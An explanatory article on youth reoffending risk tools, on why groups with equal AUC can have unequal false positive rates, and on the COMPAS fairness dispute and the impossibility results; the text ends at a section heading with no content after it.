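# Unequal false positive rates in youth risk tools with similar AUC, and the harm of over-intervention

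## What are youth risk tools, and what counts as a false positive?

A youth risk tool is a checklist, scoring scheme or statistical model that estimates how likely a young person is to reoffend. Juvenile courts, probation services and welfare agencies in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia use these tools, mostly on people aged 12 to 18 who are already in trouble with the law. Reoffending means committing a new offence within a set follow-up period. Since nobody observes every offence, agencies and researchers measure reoffending from official records, usually of arrests, charges or convictions. The tools normally give the estimate as a label of low, moderate or high risk, which officials consider when deciding whether to drop a case, how closely to supervise someone, or whether to send them away from home.

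A false positive is a young person whom a tool labels high risk but who then has no recorded new offence. Such errors can lead to over-intervention, a response more intensive or restrictive than the young person's actual risk or needs call for. They also raise a fairness problem, because a tool can rank young people equally well within each of two groups and still flag a much larger share of those with no recorded new offence in one group than in the other.

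### Who uses the tools, and for which decisions

The US state of Ohio has a separate tool for each stage of a case, so its system illustrates the decisions involved. The University of Cincinnati, which developed and owns the Ohio Youth Assessment System, lists five tools. The diversion tool has six items, takes about ten minutes, and helps staff decide who can safely leave the formal system. The detention tool, also six items long, gives the court an estimate of the risk a young person would pose if released before trial. The disposition tool is used after the court has ruled against the young person ("disposition" is the juvenile-court word for a sentence) and covers seven areas of life, including family, friends, schooling and substance use. The residential tool assesses young people living in a facility, and the reentry tool reassesses them after a long stay to prepare for their return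 home.

Scores also affect young people who stay at home. Fredrick Butcher and Jeff Kretschmar of Case Western Reserve University write on the juvenile justice news site JJIE that a risk level can determine how often someone on probation must meet an officer or take a drug test, and which programmes they can enter.

All this is based on what criminologists call the risk principle, which holds that agencies should match the intensity of a service to the person's risk, giving the most to those at highest risk and very little to the rest. In practice, agencies do seem to leave many low-risk young people alone. Skeem, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Based Services, Reoffending, and Rethinking Service Approaches for Justice-Involved Youth*, followed 3,380 young people whom police and others had referred to courts in three US states. Assessors rated 43% of them low risk, and 62% of that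 group received no sanction, a minor one, or an informal resolution.

### Scores and structured judgement

The best-known score-based tool is the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (YLS/CMI). It has 42 items, each marked present or absent, and the score is the number marked present. The items cover eight domains: past and current offences, family, education or work, peers, substance abuse, leisure, personality and behaviour, and attitudes. According to *The Utility of the YLS/CMI-SV for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2014), the guidelines call for a probation officer or mental health professional to complete the inventory using interviews with the young person, clinical records and other sources.

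A risk score becomes a label only when someone sets cutoffs on the scale. *The Predictive Validity of Savry Ratings for Assessing Youth Offenders in Singapore* (Chu, Goh and Chong, 2015) reports that, for boys under community supervision there, scores of 0 to 10 are low risk, 11 to 19 moderate, 20 to 26 high and 27 to 42 very high. Whoever sets the cutoffs looks at how scores are distributed and how often people with each score reoffend, but also has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept. A boy who scores 20 is high risk under these cutoffs, but would be moderate in a jurisdiction that started the high band at 22.

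Florida uses the Positive Achievement Change Tool (PACT), which Models for Change's *Review of Evidence-Based and Promising Risk/Needs Assessment Tools for Juvenile Justice* treats as a version of the Washington State Juvenile Court Assessment. Staff can repeat the assessment during a case. *Community Context and Risk Assessment* (2025) used the records of 2,877 young people in Florida who each had four full assessments within three years, and it counted any rearrest within 365 days as reoffending.

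The Ohio tools are also score-based. In 2005 Ohio's 88 counties were using 77 different assessment instruments. The state commissioned a common system, and Latessa, Lovins and Ostrowski (2009), in *The Ohio Youth Assessment System*, describe how they built it. They collected data on 2,457 young people and followed them for an average of 10 to 14 months. For the diversion tool, they tested 61 possible predictors of new arrests and kept the six with a statistically significant link. They chose arrest as the outcome because courts decide cases so slowly that few rulings would have come through in that time. An Ohio score is therefore a forecast of arrest. The researchers also wanted staff to be able to override a score, but only in extraordinary circumstances and with somebody checking the overrides.

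In structured professional judgement, a trained assessor rates a fixed list of factors and then decides the risk level without using a formula. The most widely studied example for young people is the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth, or SAVRY, which has 24 risk factors and six protective factors, all listed in *The Predictive Validity of the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth* (Ortega-Campos, García-García and Zaldívar-Basurto, 2017). Ten risk factors are historical (such as early violence, maltreatment in childhood and poor school achievement), six are social (such as delinquent friends and poor parental management) and eight are individual (such as impulsivity, low empathy and substance use). The assessor rates each risk factor low, moderate or high, marks protective factors such as strong attachments as present or absent, and then gives a summary rating of low,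 moderate or high risk. Researchers who test the SAVRY often convert the factor ratings to 0, 1 and 2 and add them up, but that sum does not determine the summary rating.

Jung and Thomas (2022), in *A Compendium of Risk and Needs Tools for Assessing Male Youths*, point out that a score-based tool can miss relevant factors that are not on its list. A professional's overall judgement, they note, allows subjectivity and bias and does not correspond to any stated probability of reoffending. This difference matters less for counting errors, because both designs end in a label that one can compare with what happened next.

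### Counting the errors

Suppose a probation service assesses 100 young people, and its tool flags 40 of them as high risk. Over the next year, police rearrest 30 of the 100, including 20 of those flagged. The tool therefore flagged 20 people who were not rearrested, missed 10 who were, and correctly did not flag the other 50.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The score at or above which a young person gets the label "high risk" | The score that 40 of the 100 reach |
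| Base rate | The share of the group with a recorded new offence | 30 of 100, or 30% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Among those who do not reoffend, the share labelled high risk | 20 of 70, or 29% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | Among those who do reoffend, the share not labelled high risk | 10 of 30, or 33% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Among those labelled high risk, the share who reoffend | 20 of 40, or 50% |
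| Calibration | A given score goes with the same rate of reoffending in every group | Needs two or more groups to compare |
| AUC | The chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect ranking) | About 0.73, worked out below |

People often confuse FPR and PPV because the same 20 young people are the errors in both. The FPR is the chance that a young person who will not be rearrested gets the high-risk label, which is 29% in this example. A judge deciding the case of someone labeled high risk needs the PPV, the chance that a young person with that label will be rearrested, which here is 50%.

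All these figures except the base rate, calibration and AUC depend on the threshold. If the service raises the threshold and flags only the 15 highest scorers, of whom police rearrest nine, the FPR falls to 6 of 70, or 9%, but the tool flags only 9 of the 30 reoffenders, a hit rate of 30%. (The hit rate is 100% minus the FNR.) If the service instead lowers the threshold until it flags 60 young people, 25 of whom reoffend, the hit rate rises to 83% and the FPR to 50%.

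The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off, with the FPR on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. It starts at 0% on both axes, where the service flags nobody, and ends at 100% on both, where it flags everybody. In between, it passes through a point for every possible threshold, here (9%, 30%), (29%, 67%) and (50%, 83%). A tool that does no better than chance gives a straight diagonal line, while a better tool's curve bends up and to the left because it catches many reoffenders before it flags many young people who don't reoffend.

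AUC stands for the area under this curve, and it equals the chance given in the table. The example contains 30 × 70 = 2,100 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. If the three thresholds divide the young people into four bands, the reoffender is in the higher band in 1,301 pairs, and the two share a band in 458. Counting each tie as half gives 1,530 out of 2,100, or 0.73. Because AUC sums up the whole curve, it does not measure the errors at any one threshold.

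### How accurate are they?

Jung and Thomas cite a convention that classes AUCs from 0.56 as small effects, from 0.64 as moderate and from 0.71 as large. These labels are generous, because even at 0.71, if we pair a young person who reoffends with one who does not, the one who reoffends has the lower score in nearly three pairs out of ten.

Most youth tools have AUCs in the moderate to large range. For the YLS/CMI family, Chu, Yu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 11 studies with an average AUC of 0.64. *Creation and Validation of the Ohio Youth Assessment System (OYAS)* reports AUCs from 0.61 for the diversion tool to 0.72 for the reentry tool. Ortega-Campos and colleagues studied the SAVRY in 594 young people with court cases in Almería, Spain. Within two years, 35.5% had a new case, and the assessors' summary ratings had an AUC of 0.75.

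The most recent review of the SAVRY, *Predictive validity of the structured assessment of violence risk in youth (SAVRY)* (Barboni, von Hagen and colleagues, 2024), covered 13 reports and found AUCs from 0.44, which is worse than guessing, to 0.87. The two extremes have very wide margins of error (0.28 to 0.61 and 0.62 to 1.00), so small samples probably account for part of the spread. The reviewers looked for an explanation in the features of the young people, the assessment and the outcome measure, but found no pattern. An agency that adopts the SAVRY therefore cannot assume that it will get the Spanish result.

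Neither design is clearly more accurate. Olver, Stockdale and Wormith (2009) compared the two main tools and a psychopathy checklist across 44 studies and found them about equally accurate. The evidence for using a tool at all is stronger. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 31 studies and 45,673 risk judgements, Viljoen and Goossens found that scores on risk tools predicted offending better than professionals' unstructured judgement did.

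Researchers know more about how well these tools rank young people than about how often a particular flag is wrong. SBU, a Swedish state agency that evaluates methods in health and social care, reviewed 43 articles covering 21,698 young people. It counted a tool as useful if it had an AUC of at least 0.65, a hit rate of at least 56% and an FPR of at most 29%, the same rate as in the example above. SBU's *Risk and needs assessment regarding reoffending in adolescents* (2019) reports moderate certainty that the tools meet the AUC threshold, low certainty about the FPR and very low certainty about the hit rate, because few studies reported the last two and their samples were small.

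SBU's *Characteristics of included studies* describes a British Columbia study in which researchers scored young people on the YLS/CMI and checked their criminal records for the 12 months after discharge. The AUC for violent reoffending was 0.73, which is large by the usual convention. Yet only 14 of the 46 young people in the high and very high bands reoffended violently, a PPV of 30%. Another 21 violent reoffenders were in the low or medium bands, so the high-risk label missed 60% of those who reoffended violently.

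A low PPV is normal when the outcome is violence, which is much rarer than offending in general. Chu, Yu and colleagues studied 3,264 young people on community supervision in Singapore. Over an average of nearly five years, 37.6% reoffended, but only 10.3% did so violently. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports an average PPV of 0.41 across violence tools. It also reports that low-risk ratings were correct much more often, as 91% of people rated low risk did not offend violently.

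### The error is in the forecast

A false positive occurs when a tool wrongly predicts that a young person will go on to offend. The term can mislead in a courtroom because it suggests innocence, when the young person may well have committed the burglary or assault that brought them there. All 163 boys in the Singapore comparison of the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI, for example, had a conviction. A tool can also make an accurate prediction about someone who did not commit the original offence, since staff use diversion and detention tools before any court has ruled on guilt.

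Whether someone is a false positive depends on the outcome the tool was forecasting. A boy rated high risk for violence and later arrested for shoplifting is a false positive if the outcome is violence, but a correct prediction if the outcome is any arrest. Changing the length of the follow-up also changes how some people are classified.

False positives can do more harm in youth justice than in most uses of prediction, and they are harder to correct. A patient with a suspicious scan normally has another examination before anyone operates, but no further test can show that a young person would have stayed out of trouble. Detention also removes the chance to prove the forecast wrong at home. Forecasts about young people are less certain than forecasts about adults because young people's behaviour changes quickly and their track record is short, as Palo Alto University's *Juvenile General Violence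 Risk Assessments* explains. The response to the label can also do damage. Butcher and Kretschmar point out that closer monitoring tends to raise the rate at which people fail probation, and that mixing low-risk young people with high-risk ones can make the low-risk group more likely to reoffend, in which case the mistaken label helps cause the offence it predicted. Some young people who are wrongly flagged do have troubles that call for help, and SBU accepts that they may need support from social services, as long as it does not become too intrusive.

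## How can two groups have the same AUC and different false positive rates?

A common way to check a risk tool for bias is to calculate its AUC separately for two groups, such as Black and white young people, and see whether the figures match. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes AUC as a popular measure among criminologists who study whether algorithms are fair. Matching AUCs mean that the tool ranks young people equally well within each group, but AUC does not measure how high each group's scores are, and the high-risk label depends on how high a young person's score is.

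### Adding the same amount to every score

A group's AUC comes from comparing pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender from that group. If we add 0.3 to the score of everyone in the group, both members of each pair move up by the same amount. Whoever had the higher score still has it, and tied pairs stay tied, so the AUC doesn't change.

This argument depends only on the order of the scores, so it also covers doubling them or making any other change that keeps everyone in the group in the same order. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (Kallus and Zhou, 2019) notes this general property. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) points out that if an agency recalibrates a tool, adjusting its scores to match observed reoffending rates, the AUC stays the same unless the adjustment changes the ranking.

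The FPR does change, because the threshold has not moved. Every non-reoffender who was up to 0.3 below it now gets the high-risk label.

Suppose that in group A, the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders each follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1. The mean score is 0 for non-reoffenders and 0.74 for reoffenders. If we draw one person at random from each curve, the reoffender's score minus the non-reoffender's also follows a normal curve, with a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The reoffender therefore has the higher score 70% of the time, so the AUC is 0.70. In group B every score is 0.3 higher, so the means are 0.30 and 1.04. They are still 0.74 apart, so the AUC is still 0.70.

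With a threshold of 0.7 for both groups, the false positive rate is about 24.2% in group A and 34.5% in group B, which is the share of young people who would not reoffend but are flagged anyway. The tool also flags a larger share of the young people who would reoffend in group B (63%) than in group A (52%).

The two groups have the same ROC curve, but the shared threshold puts them at different points on it. At a threshold of 0.7, group B has the same error rates that group A would have at 0.4. To lower B's FPR to 24%, the service would have to raise B's threshold to 1.0, which would also lower B's hit rate to 52%, the same as A's.

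Something similar could happen with a checklist. Under the Singapore cutoffs for the YLS/CMI, the high band starts at 20. Suppose police record minor offences more thoroughly in one neighbourhood, and this adds two points to the score of every young person there. Those with 18 or 19 points would move from moderate to high risk, but the neighbourhood's AUC would not change. In practice the extra points would not fall so evenly, so the AUC would probably move a little. A shift in scores can also reflect a real difference in reoffending. If 30% of group A and 35% of group B reoffended, the scores in the earlier example would be calibrated.

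In one set of pretrial records, two groups had similar AUCs (0.76 and 0.75) but very different FPRs. A much larger medical study, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026), compared racial groups on 117 models that look for problems such as fractures and pneumonia in chest X-rays. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either of the two hospitals tested. At one hospital, however, the FPR differed significantly for 107 models, and the median gap was 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the problem. At the other, it differed significantly for 54 models, with a median gap of 6.

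The group with the lowest FPR also tended to have the lowest hit rate, which is what a shift in scores would produce. A non-significant difference in AUC could still be a small real one, since some of the groups were small (the test data included only 552 Hispanic patients). But a small difference in ranking would not by itself explain 12 extra false alarms per 100. Some of the gap may come from differences between the patient groups. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) also found shifted error rates between groups in chest X-ray models, and the gaps shrank when they resampled the test images to correct for differences in the groups' make-up and disease rates.

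### ROC curves that cross

In the shifted example, the two ROC curves are identical, but curves with different shapes can also have the same area under them. Vogel, Bellet and Clémençon (2020) point out in *Learning Fair Scoring Functions* that equal areas guarantee only that two continuous ROC curves meet somewhere. That point may be far from the threshold an agency uses.

A hypothetical group C has the same mean scores as group A, 0 for non-reoffenders and 0.74 for reoffenders. Scores vary more among C's non-reoffenders than among A's, with a standard deviation of 1.18, and less among its reoffenders, with a standard deviation of 0.77. The AUC is again 0.70. At a lenient threshold of 0, the tool works better for C, because the FPR is 50% in both groups but the tool catches 83% of C's reoffenders and 77% of A's. At a strict threshold of 1.4, the tool works worse for C, with a higher FPR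 (12% against 8%) and a lower hit rate (20% against 25%). This matters in youth justice because the most serious decisions, such as detention, should depend on the strictest thresholds, where only a small part of the ROC curve is relevant.

Vogel and colleagues give an example from lending, where a high score means someone is likely to repay. The two groups have the same AUC. If the bank lends only to people who score at least 0.85, it turns away 30% of the creditworthy applicants in one group and 60% in the other. These rates are equal only at a threshold of 0.72, where the bank would also lend to about a quarter of the people who will not repay.

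ROC curves also cross in real data. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) tested models that predict who will drop out of an online course. For one model and one business course, the curves for men and women met at only four points. At any other threshold, the model's error rates differed between the two groups.

### Low, moderate and high

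Many youth tools report only a risk band, and the SAVRY's summary rating has no underlying score. A tool with three bands has only two thresholds, so its ROC curve has two points between the corners, joined by straight lines. Here are two invented groups, with the percentage of young people in each band.

| | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group D, non-reoffenders | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Group D, reoffenders | 30 | 40 | 30 |
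| Group E, non-reoffenders | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Group E, reoffenders | 10 | 30 | 60 |

In group D, the reoffender is in the higher band in 51% of pairs, and the two share a band in 33%. Counting ties as half gives an AUC of 0.675. Group E is group D's mirror image and has exactly the same AUC, but its FPR for the high-risk label is 30%, compared with 10% in D.

With a numerical score, an agency could look for a threshold in each group that made the FPRs equal, but it can't do that when it has only bands. Counting only "high" as a flag gives FPRs of 10% in D and 30% in E, and counting "moderate" as well gives 40% and 70%. The closest match comes from flagging "moderate" and "high" in D but only "high" in E, which gives 40% and 30%, so D then has the higher rate. Bands also hide how near people are to a cutoff, so an agency couldn't tell whether many of E's non-reoffenders are only a point into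 the high band, in which case a small change to the cutoff would remove much of the gap.

### One AUC for everybody

Studies often report a single AUC for the whole sample. Kallus and Zhou show that this pooled AUC is a weighted average of the AUCs for same-group pairs and for pairs whose reoffender and non-reoffender come from different groups. A small group contributes few pairs, so the tool can fail in that group with little effect on the pooled AUC.

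Suppose that 80% of the young people a service assesses belong to one group and 20% to another, and that the two groups have equal base rates. Of the pairs used to calculate the pooled AUC, 64% are within the larger group, 32% are mixed, and 4% are within the smaller group. Suppose also that the AUC is 0.72 in the larger group and 0.55, barely better than guessing, in the smaller one. If the scores again follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the two groups have the same average score, the AUC for mixed pairs is 0.64. The pooled AUC is 0.69, which looks respectable. With the same threshold as before (0.7 above the mean of the larger group's non-reoffenders), the larger group has an FPR of 24% and a hit rate of 55%, while the smaller group has an FPR of 35% and a hit rate of 42%.

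Calculating the AUC for each group separately would reveal this problem if someone thought of the right groups. *SubROC* (2025) presents a method that searches a dataset for subgroups in which a model's AUC is unusually high or low. This search would still miss the shift between groups A and B, because each has an ordinary AUC of 0.70. If A and B are the same size and have the same base rate, their pooled AUC is also 0.70.

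### Comparing reoffenders in one group with non-reoffenders in the other

Kallus and Zhou propose measuring the mixed pairs separately. Their cross-group AUC, or xAUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender from the other. Any two groups have two xAUCs, depending on which group the reoffender comes from, and a gap between them means that the mistakes fall more heavily on one group.

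For normal curves, the xAUC depends on the gap between the two means divided by the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. For A's reoffenders against B's non-reoffenders, that is (0.74 − 0.30)/√2 = 0.31, which gives an xAUC of 0.62. For B's reoffenders against A's non-reoffenders, it is 1.04/√2 = 0.74, which gives 0.77. So a non-reoffender from B scores higher than a reoffender from A in 38% of pairs, compared with 23% for a non-reoffender from A and a reoffender from B. If a programme gives its 20 places to the people with the highest scores, these comparisons help determine who gets them.

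Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on records from the debate over COMPAS, a US risk tool for adult defendants. Its AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.74) than for white ones (0.70). But when a Black defendant who did not reoffend was paired with a white defendant who went on to commit a violent offence, the model ranked the Black defendant as safer in only 60% of pairs. With the races reversed, the figure was 81%.

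The xAUC is still an average over the whole range of scores, so two groups can have similar xAUCs and still differ at a particular threshold. Vogel and colleagues trained a model on COMPAS data and required non-reoffenders of both groups to have the same chance of outranking a reoffender. The overall figures were very similar, but in the top quarter of the scores, where a court might set its threshold for denying bail, the model still wrongly flagged Black non-reoffenders slightly more often. The researchers then trained the model to match the groups' scores at specific points in that top quarter, which removed the gap there with little loss of overall AUC.

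Researchers still define fairness by AUCs despite this limitation. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) describes a training method that reduces the differences among within-group and cross-group AUCs while keeping the overall AUC high. The method is meant for data in which some people's group membership is recorded wrongly. A model trained this way would avoid the large xAUC gap between A and B, but it could still have unequal FPRs at an agency's chosen threshold.

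### The area between two ROC curves

Gardner and colleagues designed a measure for curves that cross. When one curve is higher in some places and lower in others, the differences cancel out if we simply subtract one AUC from the other. Their measure, ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area), adds up the area between the two curves regardless of which is on top:

ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC₁(t) − ROC₂(t)| dt

Here t is the FPR and ROC(t) is the hit rate at that FPR, so ABROCA is the average gap between the groups' hit rates when they have the same FPR.

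ABROCA is about 0.06 for groups A and C, and zero for groups A and B, because their curves are identical. It compares the groups at equal false positive rates, but an agency with a single threshold compares them at equal scores, so ABROCA cannot detect the shift that produced the false positive rates of 24% and 34%. It also doesn't measure how well the model predicts. In Gardner and colleagues' tests on 44 courses, the model with the lowest average ABROCA (0.018) was also the worst predictor, with an AUC of 0.56. A model that guessed at random for everyone would have an ABROCA of zero.

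| Measure | A and B (B's scores are 0.3 higher) | A and C (the curves cross) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC within each group | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.70 and 0.70 |
| FPR at a threshold of 0.7 | 24% and 34% | 24% and 28% |
| FPR at a threshold of 1.4 | 8% and 14% | 8% and 12% |
| xAUC (A's reoffenders against the other group's non-reoffenders, then the reverse) | 0.62 and 0.77 | 0.68 and 0.72 |
| ABROCA | 0 | 0.06 |

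Small samples also inflate ABROCA, because chance makes any two measured curves differ a little and ABROCA adds up the differences regardless of their direction. Borchers and Baker (2024), in *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, simulated two groups whose true curves were identical, with an AUC of 0.80. The median ABROCA was 0.08 with 100 test cases, which is more than the real difference between A and C, 0.04 with 500 cases, and 0.03 with 1,000. Chance had a bigger effect when one group was much smaller than the other or one outcome was much rarer, and both are common in youth justice.

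Newer work tries to correct for this. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) proposes a significance test for ABROCA. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of models that track what students know, randomly shuffles the group labels 200 times and checks how often the shuffled data give an ABROCA as large as the real one. The audit also reports the gaps in FPR and hit rate at a threshold of 0.5, so it can catch a shift that ABROCA misses.

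### The error rate at the threshold in use

The most direct approach is to report each group's FPR at the threshold the agency uses. This captures the effects of the shift, the crossing curves and the coarse bands, because it counts the people who get the label by mistake. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool for clinical risk models, reports gaps in FPR and hit rate alongside the AUC gap and each group's calibration errors.

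An FPR applies to only one threshold, though. The gap between groups A and B is 10 percentage points at a threshold of 0.7 but only about 2 points at a threshold of 2.0, where the FPRs are 2.3% and 4.5%. B's non-reoffenders are 1.4 times as likely as A's to get the label at the lower threshold and twice as likely at the higher one. The higher threshold therefore looks fairer when judged by the difference in FPRs but less fair when judged by their ratio. An agency that changes its cutoffs, or borrows a tool from a place with different ones, has to recalculate the rates.

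The FPR also doesn't show why the groups differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will generally have different error rates in groups whose underlying risks differ.

Finally, an FPR is hard to measure in small groups because only non-reoffenders count towards it. A study would need about 300 non-reoffenders in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 24% and 34%. Petersen and colleagues had the same problem with AUC and calibration when they studied 4,652 young people in Catalonia who had taken part in an educational programme after a conviction. They set aside a fifth of the records for testing and compared 41 overlapping groups, defined by sex, age, area of origin and province, each with at least 100 young people.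 About a third of the sample reoffended, so a group of 100 would contain only about 66 non-reoffenders. The margins of error for the small groups were so wide that the researchers could not reliably say whether the model was fair.

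## Does a higher false positive rate mean that a tool is unfair?

Since 2016, when journalists published an analysis of COMPAS, a US risk tool for adult defendants, researchers have argued about whether a large gap in false positive rates is evidence of bias. The arithmetic in that dispute applies to any tool that sorts people by risk, and most of the ethical arguments also apply to young people.

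### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, rates a defendant's risk of a new offence within two years on a scale from 1 to 10. Its maker, formerly called Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

In *Machine Bias*, an article for ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) compared two people booked into the county's jail over minor thefts. An 18-year-old Black woman who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, and whose record consisted of juvenile misdemeanours, scored 8. A 41-year-old white man with convictions for armed robbery scored 3. Two years later she had no new charges, and he was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

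Two cases can't establish a pattern, so the reporters obtained the scores of thousands of defendants and checked who was rearrested. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the counts, treating a medium or high score as a flag and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
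| Not rearrested, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| FPR | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged, and among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score.

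Northpointe defended COMPAS with the last row of the table. Flags were correct 63% of the time for Black defendants and 59% of the time for white defendants, which is close to predictive parity. On this view, a tool is fair if its warnings are equally reliable for every group.

Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel, three criminal justice researchers, also defended COMPAS in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed the records of 5,278 Black and white defendants and found an AUC of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white ones. They thought this contradicted ProPublica, but two groups can have the same AUC and very different false positive rates. Their rearrest rates for each risk band are more relevant. Police rearrested 35% of low-risk Black defendants and 29% of low-risk white ones. The figures were 56% and 53% in the medium band, and 75% and 73% in the high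 band. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk of Black defendants, they would have been rearrested less often than white defendants in the same band, but they were rearrested slightly more often.

Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when ProPublica counted only high scores as flags, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the gap. Flores and colleagues also argued that Northpointe had designed the scale for people on probation, not for people awaiting trial. That is a fair criticism of how the county used COMPAS, but it doesn't affect the error rates in the table.

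*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the way the reporters had built their dataset left too many reoffenders in it. Correcting this mistake lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the PPV. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, because the first is calculated only among defendants who did not reoffend and the second only among those who did.

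### Why both sides had the numbers right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are connected. Her equation follows from the definitions. Suppose a service assesses N people, and a share p of them, the base rate, reoffend. The tool flags a share (1 − FNR) of these reoffenders, so the number of correct flags is:

correct flags = p × N × (1 − FNR)

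Of all the flags, a share PPV are correct and a share (1 − PPV) are false. So for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones:

false flags = p × N × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

The FPR is the number of false flags divided by the number of non-reoffenders, which is (1 − p) × N. N cancels, leaving:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

This gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for the Black defendants in Broward County and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for the white defendants, the same false positive rates that ProPublica reported.

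If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, the first term differs between them and the second does not, so the FPR and the FNR can't both be equal across the groups. An agency could still equalise one of the two at the expense of the other. Chouldechova worked out an example for Broward County. If flags had been right 59% of the time for both races, and the FPR for Black defendants had been lowered to match that for white defendants, COMPAS would have missed about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend, instead of 28%. She thinks it may sometimes be better to give up equal PPVs instead.

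Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that doesn't depend on a threshold. They consider scores that are estimates of probability, and three conditions that one might want such scores to meet:

- The scores are calibrated within each group, so that of the people given a 30% risk, 30% reoffend.
- Non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
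- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a tool can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate. A short argument shows why. When scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. If non-reoffenders have an average score of x and reoffenders an average of y, then p = (1 − p)x + py, which rearranges to:

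x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

Suppose one group has a base rate of 32% and the other 46%, and each group's average score equals its base rate. If reoffenders average 50% in both groups, non-reoffenders must average 24% in the first group and 43% in the second. Both averages can be the same across the two groups only if reoffenders average 100% and non-reoffenders average 0%, which is perfect prediction.

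Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Youth tools, with AUCs mostly between 0.6 and 0.75, are far from perfect. The theorem applies to every way of assigning risk estimates, including human judgement, so replacing a formula with a trained assessor does not avoid the problem.

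### A calibrated tool with a large gap

This example shows how big the gap in false positive rates can be when nothing is wrong with the scores. Suppose a youth tool has an AUC of 0.70 in each of two groups, and that 32% of group A and 46% of group B reoffend. As before, the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, non-reoffenders average 0 and reoffenders 0.74. In group B, both averages are 0.80 higher, so that a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in both groups.

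The agency flags everyone whose risk is at least 40%, which corresponds to a score of 0.84. That cutoff is well above the average non-reoffender's score in group A but only 0.04 above the average non-reoffender's score in group B, so the agency flags nearly half of group B's non-reoffenders.

| Per 1,000 young people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 320 | 460 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 147 | 349 |
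| Reoffenders missed | 173 | 111 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 136 | 261 |
| Non-reoffenders not flagged | 544 | 279 |
| FPR | 20% | 48% |
| FNR | 54% | 24% |
| PPV | 52% | 57% |

A 14-percentage-point difference in the base rate has led to a 28-point difference in the FPR. Chouldechova's equation separates three causes. The first term, p/(1 − p), is 1.8 times as large for group B as for group A. The tool also catches a larger share of B's reoffenders (76% against 46%), which multiplies the FPR by another 1.65. But B's flags are right slightly more often, which lowers the FPR by about a fifth. Together, these factors make B's FPR 2.4 times A's.

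The PPVs differ a little even though the scores are calibrated. Calibration concerns people with the same score, while the PPV averages over everyone above the threshold, and group B has more people far above it. As Chouldechova also points out, unequal PPVs do not necessarily mean that a tool is miscalibrated.

We therefore can't tell from the false positive rate alone whether a tool exaggerates one group's risk. In the earlier example, where one group's scores are all 0.3 higher, the false positive rates don't depend on whether that group really reoffends more often or the tool overstates its risk. We can tell the two cases apart by comparing how often people with the same score reoffend in each group.

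Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5. A judge who treated women and men with the same score alike would therefore have been harsher on women than on men of the same risk.

### Would a better model close the gap?

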